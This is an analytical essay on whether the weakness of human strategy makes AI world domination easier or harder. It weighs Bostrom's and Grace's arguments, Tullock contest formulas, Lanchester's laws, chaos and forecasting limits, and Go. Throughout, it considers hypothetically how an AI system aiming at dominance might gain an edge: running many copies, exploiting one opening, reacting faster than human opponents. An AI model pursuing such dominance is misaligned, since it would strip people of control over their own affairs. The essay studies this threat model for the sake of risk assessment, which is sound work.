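# Does weak human strategy make it easier or harder for AI to dominate?

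## The argument and the two conclusions drawn from it

Strategic dominance is a position from which one side can get its way against all others combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's very similar term, "decisive strategic advantage," means a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. No state has ever dominated the whole world, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an AI system could.

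Part of that disagreement concerns strategy. Strategic skill here means the ability to choose actions that advance a goal against opponents, given fixed resources. Resources are everything else that helps a side win, including numbers, wealth, technology, allies, institutions and legal standing. A general who beats an equally armed enemy with half as many troops has probably shown skill, but with twice as many, even a general with very little skill might win. Skill and resources become harder to separate over time, because a side that plans well for thirty years ends up with more money and allies. Any claim about the value of skill therefore has to hold resources constant at a particular moment.

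### Practice without a simulator

Computers became superhuman at board games with the help of simulators, which are models of a game or environment where a system can easily practise many times. The rules of chess serve as a simulator because they determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. It played millions of games against itself, adjusting its neural network along the way to judge better which moves were good and which positions led to wins. It also used the rules to look ahead during play. Poker programs reached superhuman play in a similar way, even though poker players cannot see each other's cards, so hidden information alone does not prevent this. The method works because a computer can deal as many hands as it likes under exactly the right rules.

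War and politics lack the exact rules, repeatable positions and clear results that helped AI master chess. Nobody can write rules that compute how an ultimatum in July 1914 would change Europe by August. A system that practised on a wargame would become good at playing by the designers' guesses about war. A government also cannot replay a crisis to see what another choice would have done, and people argue for decades about who came out ahead. Sceptics therefore conclude that AI will not become superhuman at strategy by the route that worked for chess.

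The usual reply is that humans dominate the planet without having had such a simulator. They learned from their own lives, from elders and books, and from rough rehearsals. This counterexample is enough to refute the claim that dominance requires perfect practice. It does not answer the narrower worry that AlphaZero's methods will not carry over, and that an AI system would have to learn strategy from few and messy examples, as humans do.

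However, humans are not obviously good at strategy. In 1914, the leaders of the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires chose to go to war to preserve their empires, and none of those empires survived it. People draw opposite conclusions about what it means if humans dominate despite such failures.

### Two readings of the same fact

On the lower-bar reading, dominance by weak strategists shows that a modestly better strategist could dominate them:

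1. Humans dominate the planet.
2. Humans are poor strategists.
3. Humans came to dominate because they were nevertheless better strategists than their rivals.
4. A lead over humans would work for an AI system as the human lead worked against other species.

Conclusion: an AI system only modestly better than humans at strategy could dominate them.

On the higher-bar reading, dominance by weak strategists shows that something other than strategy produced it:

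1. Humans dominate the planet.
2. Humans are poor strategists.
3. Strategy that poor cannot explain dominance, so other things must: numbers, institutions, inherited knowledge, time.
4. Better strategy does not by itself give a side those things.

Conclusion: better strategy alone would win an AI system much less than the lower-bar reading implies.

Which conclusion follows depends on what caused human dominance, and the premises the two conclusions share don't establish that cause. When a weak player wins a game, the win alone doesn't show whether the game required little skill or the player won for some other reason.

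Authors have defended both causal stories, though not in response to the point about simulators. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same main title as his later book, attributed humanity's position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, and called brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this kind of explanation is wrong ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). She says intellect helps, but humans are powerful mostly because they share their discoveries, accumulate them over generations and coordinate in large numbers.

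The two positions are closer than they look, since Bostrom also thinks brains work through social organisation and the accumulation of technical advances. He and Grace disagree about what to expect from a newcomer with a better brain. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician of almost mythical ability, joined it. She argues that if a hundred thousand people together can make a new weapon, nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one. The lower-bar conclusion is therefore ambiguous, because "better than humans" could mean better than one person or better than all the people and organisations that would oppose the system. Only a system that is better in the second sense would come close to dominance.

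Grace does not find her account entirely reassuring, because her best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. That would considerably weaken premise 4 of the higher-bar reading.

The word "modestly" matters too, and some of those who worry most about AI do not rely on it. Grace's outline of the case she criticises includes the modest version, in which highly destructive ideas may be available to minds only mildly beyond our own. By contrast, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the likely advantages of AI as "anything but small". It notes that transistors switch billions of times a second while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so a machine could think 10,000 times faster even if it took a thousand transistor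 operations to match one neural spike. This is an argument about hardware, and fast thinking helps less when the next step is to wait for a shipment or an election. But anyone who expects a lead of that size can give up the lower-bar reading and still expect AI to dominate.

### Three meanings of "weak"

Premise 2 is worded the same way in both arguments, but its meaning may differ. Calling humans weak strategists could mean that they fall far below the best possible play, that they are barely better than their rivals, or that they are bad at achieving their own goals.

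Chess shows the difference between the first two. On the Elo scale, which rates players' strength, a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten times as much as the weaker player in games between them. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2000 points, and the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2800. (She takes these figures from guesses on an internet forum, and the wide range suggests they are rough.) Even at the low figure, a mediocre amateur beats the random mover most of the time. The same amateur loses to a grandmaster almost every time, and the grandmaster loses to a good program. So the amateur falls far short of the best possible play but still dominates the random mover. In tic-tac-toe, any attentive adult plays perfectly, so none dominates another. There is also no headroom, meaning no gap between the best human performance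 and the best performance possible.

Humans are plausibly in the amateur's position. They plan over seasons and decades, teach their plans to others and set traps that depend on what an animal will do next week. No other species comes close in strategic skill, though humans may still be far below the ceiling.

This is a problem for both readings. The higher-bar reading infers from humans being poor strategists that strategy cannot explain their dominance. That follows only if "poor" means barely better than their rivals, which is false when the rivals are other animals. Defenders of this reading therefore need separate evidence about what made humans dominant, such as the record of how knowledge accumulated, rather than human incompetence. Grace's argument relies on evidence of this kind, and it would stand even if humans were excellent strategists.

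The size of the lead is a problem for the lower-bar reading. If humans beat other species with a large lead in skill, the parallel is an AI system with a large lead over humans, and the comparison supports no conclusion about one with a modest lead. A defender could answer that the large lead came from a small cause, because human brains differ only a little from those of other apes. Grace finds this questionable because some of those small differences may be what helps humans communicate, in which case another small improvement in brains need not produce another jump.

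Most of the familiar evidence of weak human strategy shows people failing to reach their own aims, as in lost wars and revolutions that brought none of what their leaders promised. This evidence matters less to the argument than it may seem, because good strategists can also fail. When two superb players meet in a board game, one may still lose. A government that fails against other governments may have planned badly, faced opponents who planned just as well, or met with events nobody could have foreseen. Human failure rates therefore don't measure how far humans are from the limit of strategic ability or how far ahead they are of other species.

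### The "stupidest possible" species

The best-known statement about human weakness in this debate comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He suggested that humans should probably be thought of as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were in any sense optimally adapted to it. The remark closes a discussion of how far genetic selection could raise human intelligence, where Bostrom uses it to argue that Homo sapiens is unlikely to be the cleverest creature that biology allows.

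Suppose that a lineage slowly gains intelligence and that civilisation becomes possible at some threshold. Because technology develops far faster than brains evolve, the species that builds the first civilisation will still be close to that threshold when it begins to assess its own intelligence. The claim therefore supports one reading of premise 2, that humans probably fall far short of the best possible.

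It is weaker support than the phrase suggests. The superlative would require humans to have started building as soon as they were able, but anatomically modern humans had lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. They may have been only just clever enough and needed that long, which would fit the lower-bar reading. Or they may have been easily clever enough but lacked something else, such as larger populations or more accumulated techniques, which would fit the higher-bar reading.

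Bostrom's remark also concerns intelligence in general, of which strategic skill is only a part, and it leaves open how hard it would be to go beyond the human level. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely admiring review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI research may one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Human intelligence may face the same wall, he said, which could also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. In that case machines might match human intelligence, with quicker access to more knowledge, but not greatly exceed it. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses. AI systems have since gone far beyond humans in particular games, which counts against a wall at the human level in those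 games, though no opponent in them can change the rules.

The largest gap in the argument is between starting a civilisation and defeating one. Taking control from eight billion people who already have armies and power stations could require far more ability than it took to begin farming and building among wild animals.

### Whom humans dominate

Humans dominate other animals, but not completely. They decide what happens to forests, rivers and nearly every large mammal, though they have long tried and failed to get rid of rats and mosquitoes. They also don't act as one side. A species can come to cover the earth without anyone planning it, through many farmers clearing many fields, which is some reason to doubt that strategy in the strict sense had much to do with human dominance.

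Being cleverer is also not enough by itself to gain control. As Grace puts it, elephants do not rule gnats. The comparison is loose, since elephants hardly compete with gnats and have not tried to control them. But clever animals lived alongside less clever ones for many millions of years without taking control, so an advantage in intelligence must either pass some threshold or be combined with something else to bring control.

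The losing side's behavior matters most for the AI case. Deer become wary of humans and insects evolve resistance to poisons, but animals do not work out what humans intend, form alliances across species against them, copy their weapons or send spies. States do the equivalent to their rivals, and they start early, when a rival is merely gaining ground. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and it did not use those four years to take control of the world. An AI system that aimed at dominance would face opponents that respond as states do, if they noticed in time.

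Premise 4, that a lead over humans would work as the human lead over animals did, is therefore the weakest premise of the lower-bar reading. Someone could defend it by supposing a lead so large that human counter-moves would look to the AI system the way a deer's wariness looks to a hunter. Such a lead may be possible, but it would no longer be modest.

Dominance by some humans over others is the closer comparison, because the losing side could plan, negotiate and learn. The Spanish conquests in the Americas are among the few striking cases. Each case involved differences in weapons, allies and disease as well as any difference in skill, so using them as evidence requires some way to weigh skill against the other factors.

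## How skill and resources combine in a contest

Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars weigh such factors with a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from what they each put in. Gordon Tullock used the best-known one in 1980 to study lobbying, in which several firms spend money to win a favour that only one of them can have. Tullock's function and its generalisations are still by far the most popular kind, according to *Success functions in large contests* (2024).

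### Tullock's formula

In a contest between two sides, Tullock's formula sets one side's odds of winning equal to the ratio of its input to its rival's, raised to a power. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance. A side that puts in twice as much as its rival has odds of 2 to 1 if the exponent is 1, and 4 to 1 if it is 2. The exponent measures how far inputs, rather than luck, decide the contest. As it shrinks towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which inputs make no difference, and as it grows without limit, the side with the larger input always wins, however small its lead (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya 2013, *Contest functions*).

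*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) shows which assumptions lead to this formula. The main ones are that more effort always helps, that equal efforts give equal chances, and that a third party's effort does not affect how two sides fare against each other. If we also assume that only the ratio of efforts matters, Tullock's formula is the only one that fits.

Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, extended this work to contests with several inputs. Some inputs can be things that a contestant cannot change during the contest, such as an athlete's talent. In one of their examples the inputs multiply, and each has its own exponent. With strategic skill and resources as the two inputs, it becomes:

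odds of winning = (skill ratio)^a × (resource ratio)^b

Here a is the return to skill and b is the return to resources. If a side has 10% more skill than a rival with equal resources, its chance of winning is 52% when a is 1 and 72% when a is 10. The same improvement adds much less to the chances of a side that starts far behind. With a at 10, becoming 10% more skilled would raise a 0.1% chance of winning to only about 0.26%. An underdog can therefore lose nearly every time even when the return to skill is high.

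Rai and Sarin also give an example in which skill and resources are added, so a side with enough skill could win with no resources. When the two are multiplied, a side with no resources has no chance, which seems closer to the truth for strategy because a plan needs people or machines to carry it out.

### One victory, many explanations

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose humans beat their rivals at odds of 1,000 to 1, and two people explain this differently.

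The first person thinks humans won because they had twice their rivals' skill, with equal resources. Two to the tenth power is 1,024, so on her view a must be about 10. She can't infer anything about b from the victory, because she assumes the two sides' resources were equal.

The second person credits resources. He thinks that humans had 100 times their rivals' resources, that b is 1.5, and that a is 0. This also gives 1,000 to 1, since 100^1.5 is 1,000.

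Suppose an AI system has twice human skill and a thousandth of human resources. If skill explains the human victory, the system's skill multiplies its odds by about 1,000. Its smaller resources divide them by 1,000 if b is 1, which leaves about even odds. If resources explain the victory, the extra skill doesn't change its odds, which are about 1 to 30,000. The two people agree about the past, but their odds for the AI system differ by a factor of about 30,000.

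The even odds depend on the first person's guess for b, which she made without evidence. If she had chosen 1.5, the system's odds would have been about 1 to 30.

The disagreement would remain even if both people accepted that humans had twice the skill and 100 times the resources, because one victory gives only one equation with two unknowns. Each row below is consistent with humans winning at odds of about 1,000 to 1.

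| Return to skill (a) | Return to resources (b) | Odds for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 to 1 in its favour |
| 6 | 0.6 | about even |
| 3.3 | 1 | 100 to 1 against |
| 0 | 1.5 | 30,000 to 1 against |

A second contest with the same exponents but a different mix of skill and resources would help us estimate them. Such contests are hard to find because skill and resources tend to rise together. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, point out further problems with records of battles. Historians who rate each army's leadership and morale already know which army won, and this may influence their ratings. An army that is clearly winning may also hold back troops, so the result of the battle affects the inputs that are supposed to explain it.

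### Why human weakness cuts both ways

The claim that humans are weak strategists affects the two explanations differently. If skill explains the victory, a smaller human edge implies a larger return to skill, *a*. With equal resources and odds of 1,000 to 1, *a* is 1.5 for a 100-fold edge in skill, about 10 for a twofold edge, and about 72 for a 10% edge. In the last case, an AI system only 10% more skilled than humans, with equal resources, would also have 1,000-to-1 odds of winning, which illustrates the lower-bar reading.

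If resources explain the victory, a may be close to zero. Humans could then have won easily even if they were barely better strategists than their rivals, or worse ones. An AI system with better strategy but few resources would gain almost nothing from that strategy, so the bar for AI to dominate would be higher.

If humans instead won through a 100-fold edge in skill, so that a is only 1.5, an AI system with twice human skill and equal resources would have odds of 2.8 to 1. With a thousandth of the resources and b at 1, its odds would be about 1 to 350. A large human lead over other animals is therefore weak evidence for the lower-bar reading.

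Very high values of a also have a testable consequence. If a were 72 in wars between humans, a commander 1% more skilled than an opponent with equal resources would win two times out of three, and one 10% more skilled would almost never lose. How often the more skilled side wins in human rivalries is therefore evidence for or against the lower-bar reading, though the return to skill may be different in contests between species.

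### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published equations for how two armies wear each other down. They show how many extra fighters an army needs to offset its enemy's higher quality, meaning the rate at which each fighter puts opponents out of action.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, sets out two cases. In the first, every fighter can aim at any enemy, so each army loses fighters at a rate proportional to the size of the opposing army:

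change in X per day = −(effectiveness of Y) × Y

change in Y per day = −(effectiveness of X) × X

It follows that (effectiveness of X) × X² − (effectiveness of Y) × Y² stays the same throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers at the start will therefore have fighters left when the other has none. This result is called the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to spread its shots over. A force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the individual effectiveness to draw, in which case both armies shrink to nothing together, and slightly more than that to win.

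In the second case, fighters cannot concentrate their attacks. They may be firing into an area without seeing their targets, as armies do against hidden guerrillas. Each army's losses then depend on the sizes of both armies, because shots are more likely to hit someone in a crowded area. Fighting strength is therefore effectiveness × numbers rather than effectiveness × numbers squared. Under this linear law, a force facing three times its number needs only three times the effectiveness to match its enemy. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) also applies the law to a series of one-on-one duels, which it associates with ancient warfare.

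The winner's losses also differ between the two laws. If 3,000 fighters meet 1,000 equally effective ones, the larger army finishes with about 2,830 under the square law and 2,000 under the linear law.

If effectiveness counts as skill and numbers count as resources, then in the earlier formula b equals a under the linear law and is twice a under the square law. The laws fix only this ratio. They leave no room for luck, so Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treats Lanchester's result as the extreme case of Tullock's formula in which the exponent is infinite. The ratio still determines how much skill is needed to make up for a lack of resources. To break even, a side with a thousandth of its rival's resources would need 1,000 times the skill under the linear law and a million times under the square law. In the invented example, where a was 10 and b was 1,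 twice the skill was enough.

Strategic skill, such as a general's choice of where and when to fight, is different from individual effectiveness, which a better rifle can raise. Lanchester's equations allow for strategic skill too, because a general can try to fight the enemy one part at a time. Suppose 1,000 fighters meet 1,400 who are just as effective. Under the square law, the 1,000 lose if the 1,400 stay together. If the enemy marches in two groups of 700, the 1,000 beat the first group with about 714 left, then beat the second with about 141 left. Against 3,000 equally effective fighters, they would need to catch the enemy in ten groups of 300. A commander might well manage to split 1,400 once, but ambushing 3,000 in ten separate groups would take an extremely careless opponent. Strategy can also change which law applies, for example when a small army fights in a narrow pass where most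 of the larger army cannot reach it.

The laws fit some real battles much better than others. The best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where two studies that Hwang cites confirmed the square law. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares the square law with a new model on Iwo Jima and on the battle of Kursk in 1943. In one of three tests on Iwo Jima, the square law did about as well as the new model. On Kursk, its predictions were worse than guessing the average every day. The comparison comes from people promoting a rival model, but a result worse than the average is poor by any standard. One likely reason for the difference is that the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima could neither retreat nor receive reinforcements, so the battle came close to pure attrition, while Kursk involved tanks, reserves and a German withdrawal. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation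 of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) says researchers have also applied the laws to the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine, and attributes unsatisfactory results in specific battles to random events.

Lanchester's laws are therefore poor at forecasting a particular battle, but more useful for showing that the quality needed to offset a larger force depends on how the sides fight. A single figure for the value of skill in war would leave out a difference as large as the one between 3 and 9.

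### What a small edge does over time

Tullock's formula describes one contest at one moment. Over longer periods, skill can change the resource ratio, so a small edge in skill can win eventually even if it is too small to win quickly. Suppose two sides start with equal resources and better planning lets one grow one percentage point faster each year. After 700 years it has roughly 1,000 times the other's resources (about 1,060 times if the slower side does not grow at all, and about 920 times if the two sides grow at 2% and 3% a year). If b is 1, the faster side's odds in a fight are about 1.01 to 1 after one year and about 1,000 to 1 after 700 years.

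This makes the resource explanation harder to interpret. In this example, skill built the entire 1,000-fold lead in resources but added nothing in the final contest, so someone who looked only at that contest would miss skill's role. On the higher-bar reading, humans dominate because of their numbers and institutions. Those may partly be the product of earlier skill, but they may also come from other sources, such as fertile land or luck, and the final ratio doesn't show which.

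A side whose advantage builds slowly also has to survive the early years. Suppose that the two sides fight a war to the finish once a century, that b is 1, and that skill does not help directly in the fighting. The faster-growing side has a 73% chance of winning the first war, 88% for the second and 95% for the third. Its chance of winning all seven is about 59%, and most of the risk of losing comes in the first two. A rival that understands compounding has good reason to attack early. The rival can also copy the faster side's methods, which would end the difference in growth.

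A larger advantage in growth produces a large lead sooner. A side that grows ten percentage points a year faster than its rival takes about 72 years to build a 1,000-fold lead, while a side whose lead doubles every year takes only ten. A comparison of strategic skill does not settle whether an AI system could grow that fast, for instance by running many copies of itself, because that depends on how it could get resources.

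### Limits of the formula

Skill has no natural unit, so it is unclear what "twice human skill" means, whereas "a thousandth of human resources" has at least a rough meaning because soldiers and money can be counted. A chess player with an Elo rating of 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400 in any useful sense, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. One could instead measure skill by the resources it can replace. A side would count as twice as skilled as its opponent if it had even odds with half the resources, much as a strong chess player gives a weaker one an even game by starting without a rook. In those units a equals b by definition, and the question becomes how large a handicap an AI system could overcome.

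Even with a good unit, a system's overall skill depends on which abilities a contest rewards. A system might plan supply routes better than any human but be worse at judging whether an ally is about to defect.

The exponents vary between contests and over time. Chess gives both players the same pieces, so resources make little difference once the game starts. In early modern Europe, new military technology made money more important for winning wars, which means b rose. *State Capacity* reports evidence from 374 battles consistent with that change. An estimate of a or b from one century may be wrong for the next, and may be even less reliable for a contest between humans and machines, which has never happened on this scale.

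Hirshleifer also proposed a rival formula in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' inputs, not their ratio. In Hwang's example, 2 fighters against 1 have the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000 under the ratio formula, but the same odds as 1,001 against 1,000 under the difference formula. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where both sides have full information, and the difference formula suited wars with hiding places, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. Under the difference formula, a side that commits nothing can still keep something, which may help explain why countries sometimes surrender without a fight and do not lose everything.

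The choice of formula matters most when one side is far ahead. Suppose both formulas give a side with 60 of 100 units a 60% chance of winning. For a side with 0.1 of the 100 units, the ratio formula then gives a 0.1% chance and the difference formula about 12%. Moderately uneven contests provide little evidence about which formula is right. Jia and colleagues report that researchers in other fields have found the main formulas practically impossible to tell apart with data. Jia and Skaperdas report that Hwang's estimates favoured the ratio formula for seventeenth-century European wars, but no data cover armies a thousand times larger than their opponents. The odds of 1 to 30,000 in the invented example therefore depend heavily on the formula as well as on the exponents.

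Applying the formula to strategic dominance also requires an estimate of the opponents' combined resources. The sum of what they each own is probably too high. Jia and colleagues describe experiments in which people put in less effort in a group than when they competed alone, presumably because each hoped that others would do the work. If an AI system's opponents behaved the same way, they would bring less to the contest than they own.

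The formula may also break down at thresholds. Below some minimum level of resources, better planning may not help at all, because a system with no money, no machines it can control and nobody who will act for it cannot carry out its plans. Stalemates create another threshold. Jia and colleagues discuss contests in which nobody wins unless one side outperforms the other by more than a set margin. Two nuclear-armed states are in roughly this position, since one can have far more warheads than the other and still be unable to impose its will. To dominate, a side has to exceed that margin, while its opponents only have to prevent it from doing so.

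## Whether strategies fail through human error or an unpredictable world

Plans can fail because the planners made an avoidable mistake or because something happened that nobody could have foreseen. A more careful general would have avoided an ambush that his scouts had warned him about, but he would still have lost his supply ships to a freak storm. A better strategist therefore has room to improve on plans that fail through avoidable mistakes, but little room when the cause was unpredictable.

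Unpredictability limits how much skill can help. Suppose that pure luck decides half of all wars and the better strategist wins the rest. A perfect strategist then wins 75% of wars, however bad the opponent is. Tullock's formula has no such ceiling, since enough extra skill can bring the chance of winning as close to 100% as one likes. How much a 75% ceiling matters depends on how many wars the strategist must win. A side with a 75% chance in each war wins seven in a row only 13% of the time, but it wins at least four of the seven about 93% of the time.

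Since both causes lead to lost wars, the best evidence comes from contests without luck, and from comparing people who face the same uncertainty.

### Errors people could have avoided

States sometimes lose wars they start, even though they choose the opponent and the moment. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), counted wars between states since 1816, leaving out draws. Democracies won 93% of the wars they started, while dictatorships and regimes in between won about 60%. A state can also win on the battlefield without getting what it wanted. Patricia Sullivan, in *Who Wins?* (2012), found that the five most powerful states failed to attain their main political objective in almost 40% of their military operations against weak states and armed groups since 1945.

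Sullivan's figure doesn't show whether the great powers blundered or made reasonable bets that turned out badly. The gap between democracies and dictatorships would be better evidence of error, because their leaders face the same unpredictable world. If elected leaders choose their wars better, dictators lose some wars they could have avoided. But the gap is disputed. When Alexander Downes (2009) added back wars that ended in draws and stopped counting states that joined a war late as having started it, the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. Even a real gap would only show that some humans choose better than others, not how much an AI could improve on the best of them.

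The economist Rosemarie Nagel studied a game with almost no luck in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). She asked groups of 15 to 18 students to pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and the same reasoning repeats until everyone picks 0. In the first round the average guess was about 37 and the median was 33. A guess of 33 is right if the others choose at random, and 22 is right if the others guess 33. Many students picked numbers near one of these, and most thought one or two steps ahead.

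These were errors of reasoning, since the rules were simple and the only uncertainty was what the others would guess. A student who reasoned all the way to 0 would still have lost, because the winning guess was around 24 or 25. To win, a student had to judge correctly how far the others would reason. Exploiting other people's mistakes requires a good model of those people, and a system that assumed perfect opponents would have done badly. The students' guesses also fell over the following rounds, so this kind of advantage shrinks as opponents learn.

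The clearest evidence that strategy can improve beyond the best human play comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began playing more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good.

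The rules of Go did not change in 2016, so the players improved because programs showed them better moves. The best players in the world had therefore been making avoidable errors for decades without any way of knowing it. Part of the measured gain may be imitation, since the study judged human moves with the same kind of program that the players had started to learn from. Go also has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so it shows how much unnoticed room for improvement there can be in a perfectly predictable world, and there may be less in war and politics.

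*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) is a debate among scholars of management and computing. Felipe Csaszar thinks companies miss good strategies because people can examine only a few options, whereas AI systems could generate and assess millions of combinations of business model and market. He cites a study he co-wrote in which experienced investors, on average, rated business plans from a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup accelerator. This is weak evidence that AI could improve on human strategy, because nobody ran the businesses to test the plans. Csaszar thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a clear score for AI to learn from.

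Teppo Felin argues in the same debate that AI cannot do strategy, because it learns from past patterns while strategy needs new theories about a future that hasn't happened. He says a language model with all the scientific texts of 1633 would have called Galileo's theory wrong. His argument is about who can use the headroom for better strategy. If people can devise strategies that nobody has thought of, there must still be better strategies to find. The claim that language models cannot go beyond their training data has also become harder to defend. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he used to doubt that language models could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge, but changed his mind when they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

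### Betts on whether strategy is an illusion

The political scientist Richard Betts collected the reasons for doubting that strategy controls outcomes in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000). Several concern avoidable failures, such as leaders misreading their own motives, armies pursuing their own institutional goals, and democracies settling on compromises worse than either original plan. Others concern an unpredictable world, in which chance decides a great deal, small causes have large effects, and the enemy reacts.

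Luck also distorts how we judge strategists, because ranking them by results would put lucky gamblers near the top. Britain's decision to fight on alone in 1940 looks brilliant partly because Hitler attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States the following year, and Churchill controlled neither decision.

Betts argues that sensible strategy is difficult and risky but possible. The world is complex but not completely unpredictable, and a government that gives up on strategy has no reason to think its use of force will achieve anything. He recommends simple plans, and arithmetic supports this. If each step works 90% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds 35% of the time and a three-step plan succeeds 73% of the time.

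If Betts is right, a far better strategist than any human might not look impressive. It would start fewer fights and make short plans with slack in them. Its main advantage would be declining bad bets, which helps a side that is already strong more than one with few resources that has to take risks to get anywhere.

### How far ahead anyone can see

The most direct argument that unpredictability limits AI comes from *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They accept that AI systems will far exceed humans at processing information, but argue that this ability brings diminishing returns for decisions with longer horizons. When many agents interact over many years, small differences grow, and beyond some point even the best analyst predicts no better than a simple rule of thumb.

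Barak and Edelman's main analogy is weather forecasting. Large computer models beat simple methods by a wide margin over a few days, but the margin shrinks at longer ranges until no method beats the seasonal average. They think economic forecasting follows the same pattern. They conclude that AI will have its largest advantage in work that can be checked soon after it is finished, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in running companies or countries. They also point to the fairly modest cognitive scores of political and business leaders.

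A little mathematics shows why returns diminish in a chaotic system. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. The forecast remains useful until the error passes some tolerable size, so:

useful horizon = 2 days × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Measuring today's weather twice as accurately extends the forecast by two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately extends it by only about twenty. Real weather is even harder to predict than this suggests, because very small errors grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in accuracy adds less time than the one before.

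Errors may not grow in political forecasts as they do in weather forecasts, because people make their own future more predictable through contracts, laws and election dates. Nobody has established how fast errors grow in forecasts of wars or elections. The best evidence on how well people can predict politics comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts and found that they barely beat chance and were less accurate than simple statistical extrapolation. He and Dan Gardner later wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

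In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts of slow-changing subjects over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat well-educated generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster in subjects where expertise gave no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. How far ahead skill helps therefore depends on the subject, and a better strategist may still have some advantage even over decades.

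Some of the decline is also due to the forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Both groups were predicting the same world, so much of the regular forecasters' weakness at 300 days was avoidable, although the superforecasters also got worse with distance.

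A third possible cause of poor long-range forecasts is lack of practice. As *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out, questions about events many years away take that long to resolve, so forecasters get few chances to check their predictions and improve. Forecasters may also learn habits from short-term questions that mislead them over longer periods, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people expect. Experts' five-year forecasts could therefore be close to chance even if the events are partly predictable.

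Barak and Edelman think AI systems would have a similar problem in training. If each step of a long task carries some risk of reaching a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk per step, only about 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps. AlphaZero could get around this because it could return to any position and try again. If they are right, strategic skill is hard to acquire even where the world is predictable enough to reward it.

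### Finding one opening, and reacting faster

A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI system would need only one clever strategy that gave it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. They don't claim to show this. They quote Tetlock's advice to forecasters in support of their case, but it also supports the objection. He tells forecasters to ignore questions that are trivially easy or hopelessly unpredictable and concentrate on those in between, where effort helps. A strategist can likewise choose its contests, and the world's average unpredictability matters less to someone who acts only when the odds are good.

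The strength of this reply depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt to exploit an opening has a 5% chance of success. Someone who can try 50 times without consequences will succeed at least once with 92% probability. But if one failure in five leads opponents to discover the scheme and stop it for good, the overall chance of success is only about 21%, however many attempts the strategist plans. The opening also has to be large enough, since a clever stock trade won't give anyone control of a country.

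The other reply is that a strategist who reacts quickly doesn't need to see far ahead. In the weather example, where errors double every two days, errors grow by a factor of 1.4 between checks for a side that checks the situation daily, and by a factor of 11 for a side that checks weekly. So fast reactions become more valuable when unpredictability makes long plans useless. This only works where actions take effect quickly, as in a cyberattack or a price war. Fast reactions are little help to a side that needs a factory that takes three years to build.

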